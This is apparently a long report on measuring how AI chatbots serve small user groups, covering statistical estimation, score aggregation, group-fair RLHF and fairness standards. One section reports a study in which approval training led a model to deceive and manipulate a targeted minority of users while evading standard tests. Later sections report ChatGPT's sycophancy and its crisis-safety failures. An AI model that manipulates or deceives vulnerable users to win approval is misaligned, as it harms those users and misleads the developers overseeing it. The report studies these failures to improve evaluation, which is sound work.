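Each φ (phi) describes the group. For example, one φ is 1 for women and 0 for men. Each θ (theta) is the number of points that the trait adds or subtracts. Unlike HUMAINE, the method includes a separate term for every combination of traits, so it can represent a problem that affects only older Hispanic women. To avoid fitting noise, it chooses the θs that minimise

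sum over groups of (predicted score − measured score)² / σ² + λ × (|θ₁| + |θ₂| + …)

Here σ² is the variance of the group's measured score, so uncertain scores count for less. The setting λ (lambda) penalises large terms. If λ is zero, every prediction equals the group's measured score, and if λ is very large, every group gets the same prediction. The researchers chose λ by checking which value best predicted data they had held back.

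They tested the method on hospital records, treating the full set of nearly 74,000 admissions as the truth. They repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 and estimated six measures of a program that predicts which patients will return to hospital. Structured regression and two simpler borrowing methods were all much more accurate than separate estimates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The confidence intervals from structured regression were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. A 20% reduction is useful but modest, equivalent to having about 56% more data.

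### When borrowing hides an outlier

A borrowing method relies on groups being similar, so it is least accurate for a group that differs from the others. In the example with 25 users, if the group's true success rate is 60%, the adjusted estimate will average about 76%, which is 16 points too high. A method can therefore reduce the average error across groups while increasing the error for the group that most needs attention.

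Structured regression has the same weakness. If the other terms stay fixed, the method keeps a group's own term only when the group's measured score differs from the prediction made without that term by more than λσ²/2. The variance σ² is inversely proportional to the group's size, so if the threshold is one point for a group of 400, it is 16 points for a group of 25. Below the threshold, a group's estimate depends entirely on the terms it shares with other groups.

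Herlihy and colleagues saw milder shrinkage in speech recognition, where Black men had the highest error rates and white women the lowest. Structured regression moved both rates towards the average. It moved them further when the researchers counted 105 speakers instead of 4,282 recordings, since several recordings of one person are not independent evidence. Some combinations of race and gender appeared to have a problem of their own only when the researchers counted recordings. The researchers do not take the result from counting speakers as proof that no such problem exists. They are equally cautious about one measure in the hospital data that showed no detectable differences, because the samples were too small to settle the matter.

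Later methods try to borrow more selectively. Yavuz and Kaplan (2026), in *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing*, studied school tests, where the main US assessment doesn't publish results for groups of fewer than 62 pupils. An existing borrowing method gave narrow intervals that missed the truth far too often. Their method uses the data to set how much to borrow for each predictor separately, and its intervals contained the truth about as often as intended. The review *Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) describes another approach, which sorts patient groups into clusters that respond similarly to a treatment and borrows only within each cluster.

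Testers can also combine their results with those from other tests. *SureMap* (2024) does this with results from several users of a system, such as different companies, and even one additional set of results made its estimates more accurate. Testers of a chat model could use results from the previous version, but these would obscure the harm if an update made the model worse for one group.

van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, fill small groups with artificial data instead. They train a generator on the whole test set, have it produce more members of the small group and test the model on those. This gave better estimates than the real data alone, but they worked mainly with tables of data, not conversations. The generator also learns from the whole test set, so it may make an unusual group look too much like everybody else.

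With any of these methods, the tester should look for more people from a group if its raw score is far from its adjusted estimate.

### A model that learned to exploit a few users

A rare failure is hardest to find when the model treats a few users badly because of something it detects about them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) showed that training a model to win users' approval can cause this.

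They began with Llama 3 8B, which its developer had already trained to be safe. Simulated users talked to it about a bad habit, a booking, a risky choice or politics. The training repeated three steps:

1. The model replied to the simulated users, and a second language model rated the replies from 1 to 10, as the user would.
2. The researchers took the top sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones, to imitate a thumbs up and a thumbs down.
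3. They trained the model on both sets and started again.

At first, every simulated user was *gameable*, meaning harmful replies could win their approval. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use and theft, and telling users their bookings had succeeded when the booking tool had failed.

The researchers then made the conversations about bad habits more realistic by having most users reward sound advice. The chatbot's notes on each user described gameable users as easily convinced or too dependent on the chatbot, and others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everybody else appropriate advice.

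An example with invented ratings shows why.

| The model's replies | Gameable users (2%) | Other users (98%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everybody | 4 | 8 | 7.92 |
| Encouragement for everybody | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encouragement for gameable users only | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

Treating the two types of user differently gives the highest average, so a developer who tracked only the average would see a small improvement. The selection of examples can strengthen the effect. If the top-rated 6.25% of conversations are chosen from the whole pool, gameable users could supply nearly a third of the good examples despite being 2% of the pool.

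In follow-up experiments, half of the users were gameable. When the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to exploit the gameable users even faster. The model also targeted gameable users when there were no notes and both types opened with the same message, so that it had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others, so its mistakes also harmed users outside the target group.

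A tester who knew about the red group could expose the problem with matched prompts that change only the favourite colour. With rates as far apart as 75% and 20%, about 15 conversations of each kind would usually be enough. But nobody would think to test people who like red, and even a long list of demographic groups can miss a group that is set apart only by how the model treats it.

### Standard tests and attempted remedies

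Williams and colleagues gave the trained models two standard tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and one of toxic language. Scores often hardly changed, even for models trained only on gameable users. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model. The tests contain few of the cues that trigger the behaviour, so adding thousands more questions of the same kind would not help.

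Using another model to check conversations like those used in training worked better. It detected the harm when the chatbot openly encouraged a bad habit or an extreme political view, but often missed subtler steering on bookings and risky choices. Only the developer can run this check, because outsiders don't have the training conversations. The chatbot's written reasoning was also an unreliable warning, since it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

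None of the remedies solved the problem:

- **More safety training.** The researchers mixed in standard safety data, in some runs as much as 75% of the total. The harmful behaviour remained, but scores on the standard tests improved, so the model looked safer than it was.
- **Filtering the examples.** GPT-4o mini removed conversations that it considered harmful before the model learned from them. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions worked best everywhere. With bookings, the model stopped lying about the failure and instead tried to talk users out of booking.

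Filtering with GPT-4o mini failed in two ways. It missed much of the harm in conversations about bookings and risky choices. In the other conversations, it removed most of the bad examples, but the model being trained could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

Harmful behaviour also emerged when Williams and colleagues trained three Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. These models are all old and small now, and there appears to be no published replication on newer ones. The users were simulated, and some of the situations were artificial, such as a booking tool that always fails. The study therefore shows that training a model for approval can lead it to single out a minority, but not how often this happens in real products.

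In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o that had made the model harmfully eager to please, encouraging users' doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. The company hadn't noticed the problem before launch, which is evidence that pre-launch tests can miss such behaviour. It isn't evidence that the model behaved this way specifically towards a vulnerable minority.

Users who approve of a harmful reply won't report it, so developers can't rely on complaints. OpenAI has had AI reviewers search millions of conversations for failures, quote the evidence and judge the effect on the user. Users apparently couldn't perceive some of the failures the reviewers reported. A search like this can find groups that nobody listed in advance, but only if the reviewers recognise the harm.

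### ChatGPT users in crisis

People in a mental-health crisis are a small share of chatbot users, but bad advice can do them great harm. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but for a long time did not search for signs of self-harm or distress, so they did not see how widespread disturbing conversations were.

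OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated what share of weekly users show each of three kinds of warning sign. Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. The table converts these shares into numbers of users and gives the size of the random sample that would contain 1,090 users with each sign, the number needed to detect a fall from 80% to 75%.

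| Sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Random sample needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 1.6 million |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 730,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 730,000 |

One person can show several signs, so the rows can't be added up. If ChatGPT failed every user with signs of psychosis or mania, its average success rate across users would fall by at most 0.07 percentage points.

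These are estimates of what people wrote, not diagnoses, and they are very sensitive to mistakes by the system that flags conversations. Suppose 700 of a million users really show signs of psychosis or mania. A system that catches 90% of them finds 630. If it also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it adds 9,993 false alarms, and only about 6% of the flagged users really show these signs.

The tester can correct the total if the error rates are known:

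true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this is (1.0623% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.07%, the correct rate. But if the detector actually flags 1.05% of other users and the tester believes it flags 1%, the corrected estimate will be 0.126%, nearly twice the true rate. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can matter a great deal for such rare events, and that useful detection means accepting some false alarms. It did not publish its detector's error rates, so outsiders can't calculate how far off its estimates might be.

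### Tests built around a crisis

Because random samples contain few of these users, OpenAI also wrote sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations on each subject. An automated grader checked whether the replies met the company's guidelines.

| Subject | Earlier GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |

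With 1,000 conversations, a score of 91% has a margin of error of less than 2 points. A random sample would need well over half a million users to be as precise. However, the score doesn't describe ordinary use, because OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong. ABC7 News reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help such as crisis helplines 9% of the time, a figure that seems to come from the 91% in this test. OpenAI says the error rates in these tests do not represent average use.

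Clinicians also compared replies to difficult conversations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of judgements, so a score of 92% measures agreement with OpenAI's guidelines more than agreement with clinicians.

OpenAI next tested for danger that builds up gradually. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes short safety notes that ChatGPT can carry from one conversation to another. A request that looks harmless alone may be alarming after what the user wrote the day before, and a test of single messages can't show whether the model detects the risk. Safe replies improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. They improved by 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, when the warning signs were spread over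 separate conversations.

OpenAI did not give the scores behind these percentages. An improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, and the number of people still getting unsafe replies would be very different in each case. The May report also has no new estimate of how many users are in crisis, so the figures from October 2025 remain the company's main public ones.

Fortune (2026) describes a watchdog group's 2025 study in which researchers tested ChatGPT by posing as troubled teenagers. ChatGPT usually warned them about the danger but then gave detailed plans for drug use, extreme diets or self-injury. This method can prove that a failure exists without a random sample, but it can't show how many real teenagers receive such replies.

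OpenAI has since introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which can alert parents with linked accounts to conversations about self-harm or disordered eating. Such a system can fail without anybody noticing, because the company cannot count the crises that trigger no alert. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Common Sense Media asked how often alerts fail, how long they take to arrive, and how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or give a false age.

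Outside tests in October 2026 were discouraging. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reported that Common Sense Media had tested the product extensively and found failures in five key areas. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covered a report that the alerts had not reached parents. Testers who play the teenager know which conversations should trigger an alert, so they can count missed alerts directly. By the 3/*n* rule, they would need about 300 such conversations with no missed alerts to show that the system misses fewer than 1% of crises like the ones they acted out.

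## Combining group scores into one number

Choosing between two models, or ranking them on a leaderboard, requires a rule for combining each model's group scores into one number. This section compares the usual rules using model A from the running example, whose success rates for the three user groups are 92%, 80% and 40%, and a second model, B, whose rates are 90%, 84% and 70%. As before, the groups make up 90%, 9% and 1% of users.

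### Six summaries of the same scores

| Summary | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population-weighted mean | *w*₁*s*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*s*ₖ | 90.4% | 89.3% |
| Equal-group mean | (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₖ) / *k* | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Worst-group score | lowest *s* | 40% | 70% |
| Largest gap | highest *s* − lowest *s* | 52 points | 20 points |
| Ratio | lowest *s* / highest *s* | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| Mean over the worst-served tenth | (sum of *w* × *s* over that tenth) / 0.10 | 76.0% | 82.6% |

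The worst-served tenth consists of the lowest-scoring groups, added from the lowest score up until they total 10% of users, with only part of the last group included if necessary. Here the smallest and middle groups make up exactly 10%, so model A gets (0.01 × 40 + 0.09 × 80) / 0.10, or 76.0%.

Model A wins only on the weighted mean. Among 100,000 users, switching from A to B would mean 1,800 fewer successes in the largest group, 360 more in the middle group and 300 more in the smallest. The result depends heavily on each group's share of users. If the smallest group made up more than about 4.6% of users, with the added share coming from the largest group, B would win on the weighted mean too.

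### What each summary rewards

The weighted mean counts every user equally, so developers gain most by improving the largest group. The mean also rises when badly served users leave. If the smallest group stopped using model A, its weighted mean would rise from 90.4% to 90.9% without any change to the model.

The equal-group mean gives a group of 1,000 people as much weight as a group of 90,000. Small groups therefore have a noticeable effect on the result, but the result also depends on how the tester divides users into groups. Splitting A's largest group into two halves that both score 92% would raise A's equal-group mean from 70.7% to 76.0%.

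The worst-group score depends on only one group. A model that succeeded for 71% of every group would beat B, though it would fail almost three times as many people. A tester can also hide a bad score by merging groups. Combining A's smallest group with the middle one raises A's lowest score from 40% to 76%. Because the lowest of many noisy scores is usually too low, a model tested on more groups also tends to look worse.

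The gap and the ratio measure how much success rates differ between groups, not how high they are. A model that succeeded for 40% of every group would have a gap of zero and a ratio of 1, but no group would be better off than with model A. Developers can therefore improve either measure by making the model worse for the best-served group. The ratio also depends on whether the tester counts successes or failures. If two groups have success rates of 99% and 98%, the ratio of successes is 0.99, but the model fails the second group twice as often as the first.

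The score for the worst-served tenth of users is a reasonable compromise. If A failed everyone in its smallest group, this score would fall by 4 points, compared with 0.4 for the weighted mean. Merging the smallest group with the middle one doesn't change the score, but merging it with the largest raises the score from 76.0% to 81.1%. The choice of a tenth is also arbitrary, and over the worst-served half of users, A would win by 88.8% to 88.5%.

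Most of these measures make sense only for groups. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) points out that one person with zero welfare brings the minimum down to zero, regardless of everyone else's welfare. In a pass-or-fail test, nearly every model fails for at least one person, so its worst individual score would be zero.

### Floors and sliding scales

A tester can also combine two measures by setting a floor for every group and picking the model with the best average among those that meet it. With a floor of 30%, model A wins with an average of 90.4%. With a floor of 60%, only model B qualifies, and its average is 89.3%. Raising the floor can't raise the winning average, because it only removes candidates. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) calls limits of this kind "harm-bounded" alignment and treats them as one of several goals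 a developer could train for.

Maximising an average can leave a group almost completely neglected unless there is a minimum score for each group or the weights are suitable. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proves this for a developer with a limited budget for collecting feedback. For any score above zero, however low, there is a case with two groups in which every plan that maximises the plain average leaves one group with that score, even though another plan would fully satisfy that group and also meet the other group's needs.

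Another option is a formula that slides between the mean and the minimum. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, describe one that other researchers proposed in 2024:

summary = (1/α) × ln[(exp(α*s*₁) + … + exp(α*s*ₖ)) / *k*]

As α approaches zero, the formula's result approaches the equal-group mean. It approaches the lowest score as α becomes very negative and the highest as α becomes very positive. With scores written as fractions and α set to −5, model A gets 0.58 and model B gets 0.80. The tester still has to judge how much the worst-served group should count, and expresses that judgement as a number by choosing α.

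### Weighting by people, conversations or harm

The examples so far give each person equal weight, but usage logs usually count conversations. Suppose members of the smallest group have ten conversations a week and everybody else has two. The smallest group then accounts for 4.8% of conversations, and B overtakes A by 88.52% to 88.46%. However, people may use a chatbot often because it helps them or because they keep having to repeat their questions. People who give up after one bad conversation carry little weight when conversations are counted, so a tester who wants to know how many people a model serves badly should count people.

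A tester can also weight failures by how much harm they do. Suppose a failure costs one unit of harm in the two larger groups and *h* units in the smallest, perhaps because its members ask about medicines. Per 100 users, the expected harm is

model A: 7.2 + 1.8 + 0.6*h*

model B: 9.0 + 1.44 + 0.3*h*

The two are equal when *h* is 4.8. If a failure in the smallest group is at least five times as harmful as one elsewhere, B does less harm. Nobody can measure *h* precisely, but people who disagree about its value may agree that it is well above or below 4.8. Publishing this threshold is more useful than publishing one harm-weighted score, because whoever picks *h* can tilt the score towards the model they prefer.

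### One reward model for two groups

These choices matter more when developers train a model to raise the combined score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a chat model to produce replies that a reward model scores highly. Most of the research on groups concerns RLHF.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) explains why a single reward model favours the majority. Suppose 80% of raters belong to a group that prefers long replies 90% of the time, and 20% to a group that prefers them 10% of the time. The reward model that best fits the pooled data predicts that raters will prefer a long reply 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). It therefore gives long replies a higher reward, and training pushes the chat model towards long replies for everybody.

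Chakraborty and colleagues also proved a minimum size for the error. If a group supplies a share η (eta) of the feedback, the distance between the single reward model's settings and the ones that would suit the group is at least

ε(1 − η) / 4*D*

where ε (epsilon) measures how distinctive the group's preferences are and *D* limits the size of the numbers that describe a reply. This minimum only doubles as a group shrinks from half of the raters to almost none, so unusual tastes can matter as much as small numbers.

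One experiment used GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups, varied the mix of the groups, and measured how often the reward model predicted each group's choices. The last column combines the two groups' scores, weighting each by the group's share of the training users.

| Majority to minority | Majority | Minority | Equal-group mean | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
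| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% | 68.9% |

At 10:1, the reward model was less accurate than random guessing for the minority. The equal-group mean, which the paper reports as the total, fell by almost 12 points. The weighted mean ended slightly higher than it began, so a developer who watched only that number would have seen no problem.

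### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues' remedy, MaxMin-RLHF, has two stages. First, if the raters' groups are unknown, the developer starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its assigned raters, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Then, at every step of training the chat model, the developer finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the chat model to raise that reward. A penalty keeps the chat model close to its starting point.

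The researchers tested this on Tulu2-7B, a small open model, with three pairs of opposed preferences. They measured how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's reply over the original's. Averaged over the three pairs, the model trained with MaxMin-RLHF won 56.6% of the time for the majority and 57.2% for the minority. With a single reward model trained on a 10:1 mix, the figures were 55.0% and 45.4%. MaxMin-RLHF therefore raised the minority's win rate by almost 12 points, apparently without lowering the majority's.

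That comparison probably overstates the method's benefit, because MaxMin-RLHF seems to have trained its reward models on equal numbers of users from each group. The minority's gain was only about 4 points when the baseline was a single reward model trained on an equal mix. Each test also used just 50 prompts, so a single win rate has a margin of error of about 14 points.

A more basic difficulty is that the group with the lowest reward may not be the worst served. A reward model learns only from differences between replies, so adding 5 to every reward for one group would stop that group from counting as the worst off without changing any of the model's predictions about which replies people prefer. Developers need a way to put the groups' rewards on a common scale before comparing them.

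### Later methods and the cost to the majority

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) describe MaxMin-RLHF as the standard method for treating groups with different preferences fairly. But they found that it works poorly when the worst-off group supplies less than about 20% of the data, because that group's reward model then has too little to learn from. Their version learns the common features of good replies from everyone's choices, and uses each group's choices only to learn how to weight those features for that group. On movie reviews with a 1% minority, this raised the minority's score from 0.590 to 0.687. Training on the minority's true preferences would give 0.808.

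On maths problems, sharing data raised the minority's score from 0.137 to 0.288 when the minority supplied 5% of the data, but lowered it from 0.317 to 0.277 when it supplied 15%. Borrowing data to estimate a small group's score involves a similar trade-off. The older method did better on maths with a 1% minority than with a 5% minority, so chance differences between training runs may be large.

Srewa and colleagues trained three small models, the largest with 3 billion parameters, to match different groups' answers to opinion surveys. They compared training on the average score, on the worst group's score and on a combined score with weights that adapt. Their adaptive method keeps a running score for each group and gives more weight to groups with lower scores. A group whose running score is 0.1 lower than another's, on a scale from 0 to 1, gets about 2.7 times the weight.

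Training on the worst group often lowered the average, sometimes with very little benefit to the worst group. When Llama-3.2-3B ranked answers as American demographic groups would, worst-group training scored 0.294 for the worst group and 0.434 on average, while adaptive weights scored 0.285 and 0.499. In many other tests, adaptive weights also produced a better worst-group score, so aiming only at the minimum is not always the best way to raise it. In one of the survey tasks, however, the smallest model did better on average with worst-group training. The answers treated as correct came from a model that predicts each group's opinions, not directly from people.

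*PAFO* gives the clearest figures for both sides. One of its datasets has five types of user, including three minorities that each make up 5% of users. The table shows how often reward models predicted users' choices.

| Training method | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Personalised reward model | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Personalised, with extra weight on minorities | 72.7% | 76.4% |
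| Personalised, then trained only on minorities | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| *PAFO*'s method | 74.5% | 78.7% |

Most of the minority's improvement came from personalisation, which barely lowered the majority's score. Giving minorities extra weight raised their score by 3 points and lowered the majority's by 2. Because the majority makes up 85% of users, the overall mean, weighted by group size, fell.

*PAFO* trains a specialist reward model for each group, then trains one model to reproduce whichever specialist fits each example. It needs group labels only during training. It is a *Pareto improvement* over ordinary personalisation, meaning that at least one group gains and none loses. However, the gains are in predicting people's choices, and a chat model trained on those predictions might not serve people equally well.

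*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) changes the training signal instead of the weights. It compares each reply's reward with the rewards of the user's own preference group. If one group's rewards run from 2 to 4 and another's from 6 to 8, a reply that earns 4 is excellent for the first group but falls below the pooled average.

### Different replies for different groups

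Conflicts between groups are worse when every user must get the same reply. Suppose half of users are satisfied only by reply X and the other half only by reply Y. A model that can't distinguish the two groups will satisfy half of users on average, however it chooses between X and Y, but one that is given each user's group can satisfy everyone.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed a method for this that also handles overlapping groups, such as women and parents. They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. For each of six groups, they divided the satisfaction from the best single mix of coffees by the satisfaction from the learned choice, so a ratio of 1 means the two were equally satisfying and a higher ratio is worse. In the worst-served group, the ratio averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with a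 standard method that learns one mix for everyone.

Training on the whole population had raised average satisfaction but lowered it for several groups, so the worst-served group would have been better off without it. Serving the four coffees equally often, with no learning, scored 1.12, so the new method's advantage over no learning was small in this test. The advantage was much larger in a second test, which used AI-generated ratings of six written answers (1.07 against 1.74). The method also requires information about each user's groups for every reply, which many chatbots don't have. Choosing a coffee is also much simpler than writing a reply.

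### Leaderboards with adjustable weights

A leaderboard's readers may serve very different users, so some designers let them choose the weights. Jung and colleagues built an interface for the Arena votes that lets readers select prompt topics, set the importance of each and watch the ranking change. Readers can also open the prompts behind a score. Ten people, most with professional experience with AI, tried it in interviews.

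The choice of topics can change the models' ranking a lot. None of the eight Claude models in the data made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. Minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics. An older platform, Dynaboard, lets readers weight measures such as accuracy, robustness and efficiency. Neither approach lets readers give more weight to older people or second-language writers.

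Readers can do this themselves if a tester publishes the group scores. In the running example, model A has the higher weighted mean only if

2*w*₁ > 4*w*₂ + 30*w*₃

A company whose customers are split 80%, 15% and 5% among the three groups would get 87.6% from A and 88.1% from B, so it should choose B. Adjustable weights also let a seller try combinations until its own model wins. Buyers can guard against this by setting their weights before they see any scores.

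### A minimum report

Whatever summary a tester chooses, readers need the weights, each group's score, the number of people tested, the uncertainty and a list of the groups left out, so that they can calculate a different one. Here is such a report for the two models, assuming the tester recruited 300 people from each group for each model.

| User type | Weight | People tested per model | Model A | Model B |
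|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 90% | 300 | 92% ± 3.1 | 90% ± 3.4 |
| Middle | 9% | 300 | 80% ± 4.5 | 84% ± 4.1 |
| Smallest | 1% | 300 | 40% ± 5.5 | 70% ± 5.2 |
| Weighted mean | 100% | 900 | 90.4% ± 2.8 | 89.3% ± 3.1 |

A leads by 1.1 points on the weighted mean, with a margin of error of about 4.2 points, so its lead could easily be chance. B leads by 30 points in the smallest group, with a margin of about 7.6 points. A company that picked A for its higher average would be accepting a large, well-established harm to the smallest group in return for a benefit that may not exist.

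The report should also state which population the weights describe. Wu and Bodhwani stress that a national average and an average for one age group are different targets, even when they come from the same survey. Averages for a country's adults, a chatbot's users and a company's customers are also different targets.

Each group left out of the test needs its own line in the results, with its estimated size. Suppose the test covered only English speakers, and 5% of users write in other languages. Model A's average over all users could then be anywhere from 85.9%, if it fails all of those users, to 90.9%, if it fails none of them. That range is wide enough to change which of the two models scores higher.

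## Deciding whether a difference between groups is unfair

A tester who has confirmed a gap between two groups still has to find its cause, because each cause needs a different remedy. The model may treat one group worse, that group may give the model less information or ask harder questions, or the scoring rule may suit the other group better.

### One gap with four possible causes

Suppose a chatbot that answers questions about government benefits succeeds for 84% of native speakers and 72% of people writing in a second language (these numbers are invented). The samples are large enough to rule out chance. Each row of this table gives a possible explanation for the gap.

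| Cause | How it produces 84% and 72% | Evidence for it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder questions | Everyone gets good answers to 90% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, but hard questions make up 20% of native speakers' questions and 60% of second-language writers' | The gap disappears among equally hard questions | Improve the answers to hard questions |
| Less information | Success is 90% when the first message has all the details and 50% otherwise, and 85% of native speakers but only 55% of second-language writers include them all | The gap disappears among complete messages | Train the model to ask for missing details |
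| Different treatment | Both groups ask the same questions with the same details, but imperfect English gets worse answers | The gap remains when testers send the same question in both kinds of English | Retrain the model, or correct the English before it answers |
| Faulty scoring | Both groups get good answers 84% of the time, but an automated judge wrongly fails one in seven of the good answers to second-language writers because the wording is simple | The gap disappears when experts grade the answers | Fix the judge |

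Real gaps often have several causes, and choosing the wrong remedy can do harm. For example, if the judge's scoring is flawed, a developer who trains the model to score higher will give second-language writers more complicated answers than they need.

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) explains why unequal scores alone are weak evidence of unfairness. The paper covers programs that predict yes-or-no outcomes, not chat models. Even the best possible predictor will usually score differently for groups whose circumstances differ. For example, if everyone in one group has a 95% chance of some outcome and everyone in another has a 60% chance, no predictor can be expected to be right more than 95% of the time for the first group or 60% for the second.

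They recommend adding a second comparison that adjusts for a suspected cause:

adjusted gap = group's score − everyone's score, reweighted to match the group

To keep the arithmetic simple in the benefits example, we can compare second-language writers with native speakers only. If harder questions cause the gap, we reweight native speakers' results to match the second-language writers' mix of 40% easy and 60% hard questions. Native speakers' score becomes 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 60, or 72%, and the adjusted gap is zero. If different treatment causes the gap, the two groups already have the same mix, so the gap stays at 12 points.

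An adjusted gap of zero doesn't show that the model is fair. The chatbot might do badly on hard questions because its developers collected few examples of the problems that immigrants ask about. As Pfohl and colleagues warn, the adjustment can't separate errors that no model could avoid from errors that occur because the model learned a subject poorly. Second-language writers would still get bad answers 28% of the time, so a tester should publish both the raw gap and the adjusted one. Both gaps can mislead if the people tested are unrepresentative and the tester doesn't know why.

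### Four standards of fairness

Once the tester knows the cause of a gap, they need a standard for judging it. The table applies four common standards to models A and B. Model A's success rates are 92% in the largest group, 80% in the middle group and 40% in the smallest. Model B's are 90%, 84% and 70%.

| Standard | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer for everyone | Unknown from the scores | Unknown from the scores |
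| Equal quality | Fails, with a gap of 52 points | Fails, with a gap of 20 points |
| Priority for the worst-off | Better if the priority is weak | Better if the priority is strong |
| Minimum of 60% for every group | Fails | Passes |

Group scores can't show whether a model meets the standard of giving everyone the same answer to the same question. Model A might meet it and still fail most users in its smallest group, perhaps because they need simpler language. Testing for it requires matched prompts, which differ only in what they reveal about the user's group. The standard suits questions whose right answer doesn't depend on who is asking.

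In a 1991 lecture, *Equality or Priority?* (1995), Derek Parfit described the priority view, which holds that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are, whether or not the benefit brings them closer to anybody else. The view doesn't specify how much more. Among 100,000 users, switching from A to B loses 1,800 successes in the largest group and gains 360 in the middle group and 300 in the smallest. If a success counts once in the largest group, twice in the middle and four times in the smallest, the gains are worth 1,920, which is more than the 1,800 lost, so B is better. With weights of 1, 1.5 and 3, the gains are worth only 1,440, so A is better.

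The users a model serves worst may not be the people who are worst off. Parfit asks whether priority should go to people whose lives are worse overall, people who are worse off at the moment or people with the most urgent needs. If the smallest group is well-paid tax lawyers with very difficult questions, concern for people with hard lives gives no reason to prefer B. If it is people in a mental-health crisis, their need is urgent even when their lives are otherwise comfortable.

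Philosophers use the term *sufficiency* for the idea that everyone should reach some minimum level. It is easy to check whether each group reaches the minimum, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that any particular threshold may be arbitrary. If the minimum is 70% accuracy and a developer wants as many groups as possible to reach it, raising one group from 69% to 70% counts for more than raising another from 20% to 60%. A tester can make the minimum less arbitrary by basing it on the service users would otherwise have, for example by requiring a benefits chatbot to be at least as accurate for every group as the telephone helpline it replaces.

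### Equality by making people worse off

A model that succeeded for only 40% of users in every group would meet the standard of equal quality, though it would serve nobody better than model A does. Parfit calls this the *levelling-down objection*. If inequality is bad in itself, blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one way, even though it would help no blind person, and many people find that impossible to believe.

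Developers can level down without intending to. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) tried two common software toolkits for making predictions fairer. Both narrowed the gap between men and women partly by lowering the better-served group's results. A published gap alone doesn't show which group's score changed. In cancer screening, leveling down could mean missing more cancers in one group without finding any more in the other.

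One reply is that equality is only one value among several. Parfit compares a world where everyone has a welfare level of 150 with one where half the people are at 199 and half at 200. Someone who values both equality and welfare can prefer the second world, and can reject the 40% model for the same reason. But they must still accept that levelling down is good in one respect, which critics deny.

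Other replies avoid that conclusion. People who object to inequality because it is unjust, not because it makes the world worse, can hold that we have a reason to remove it only when that helps those with less. On the priority view, there is also nothing good about the 40% model, since nobody benefits from it.

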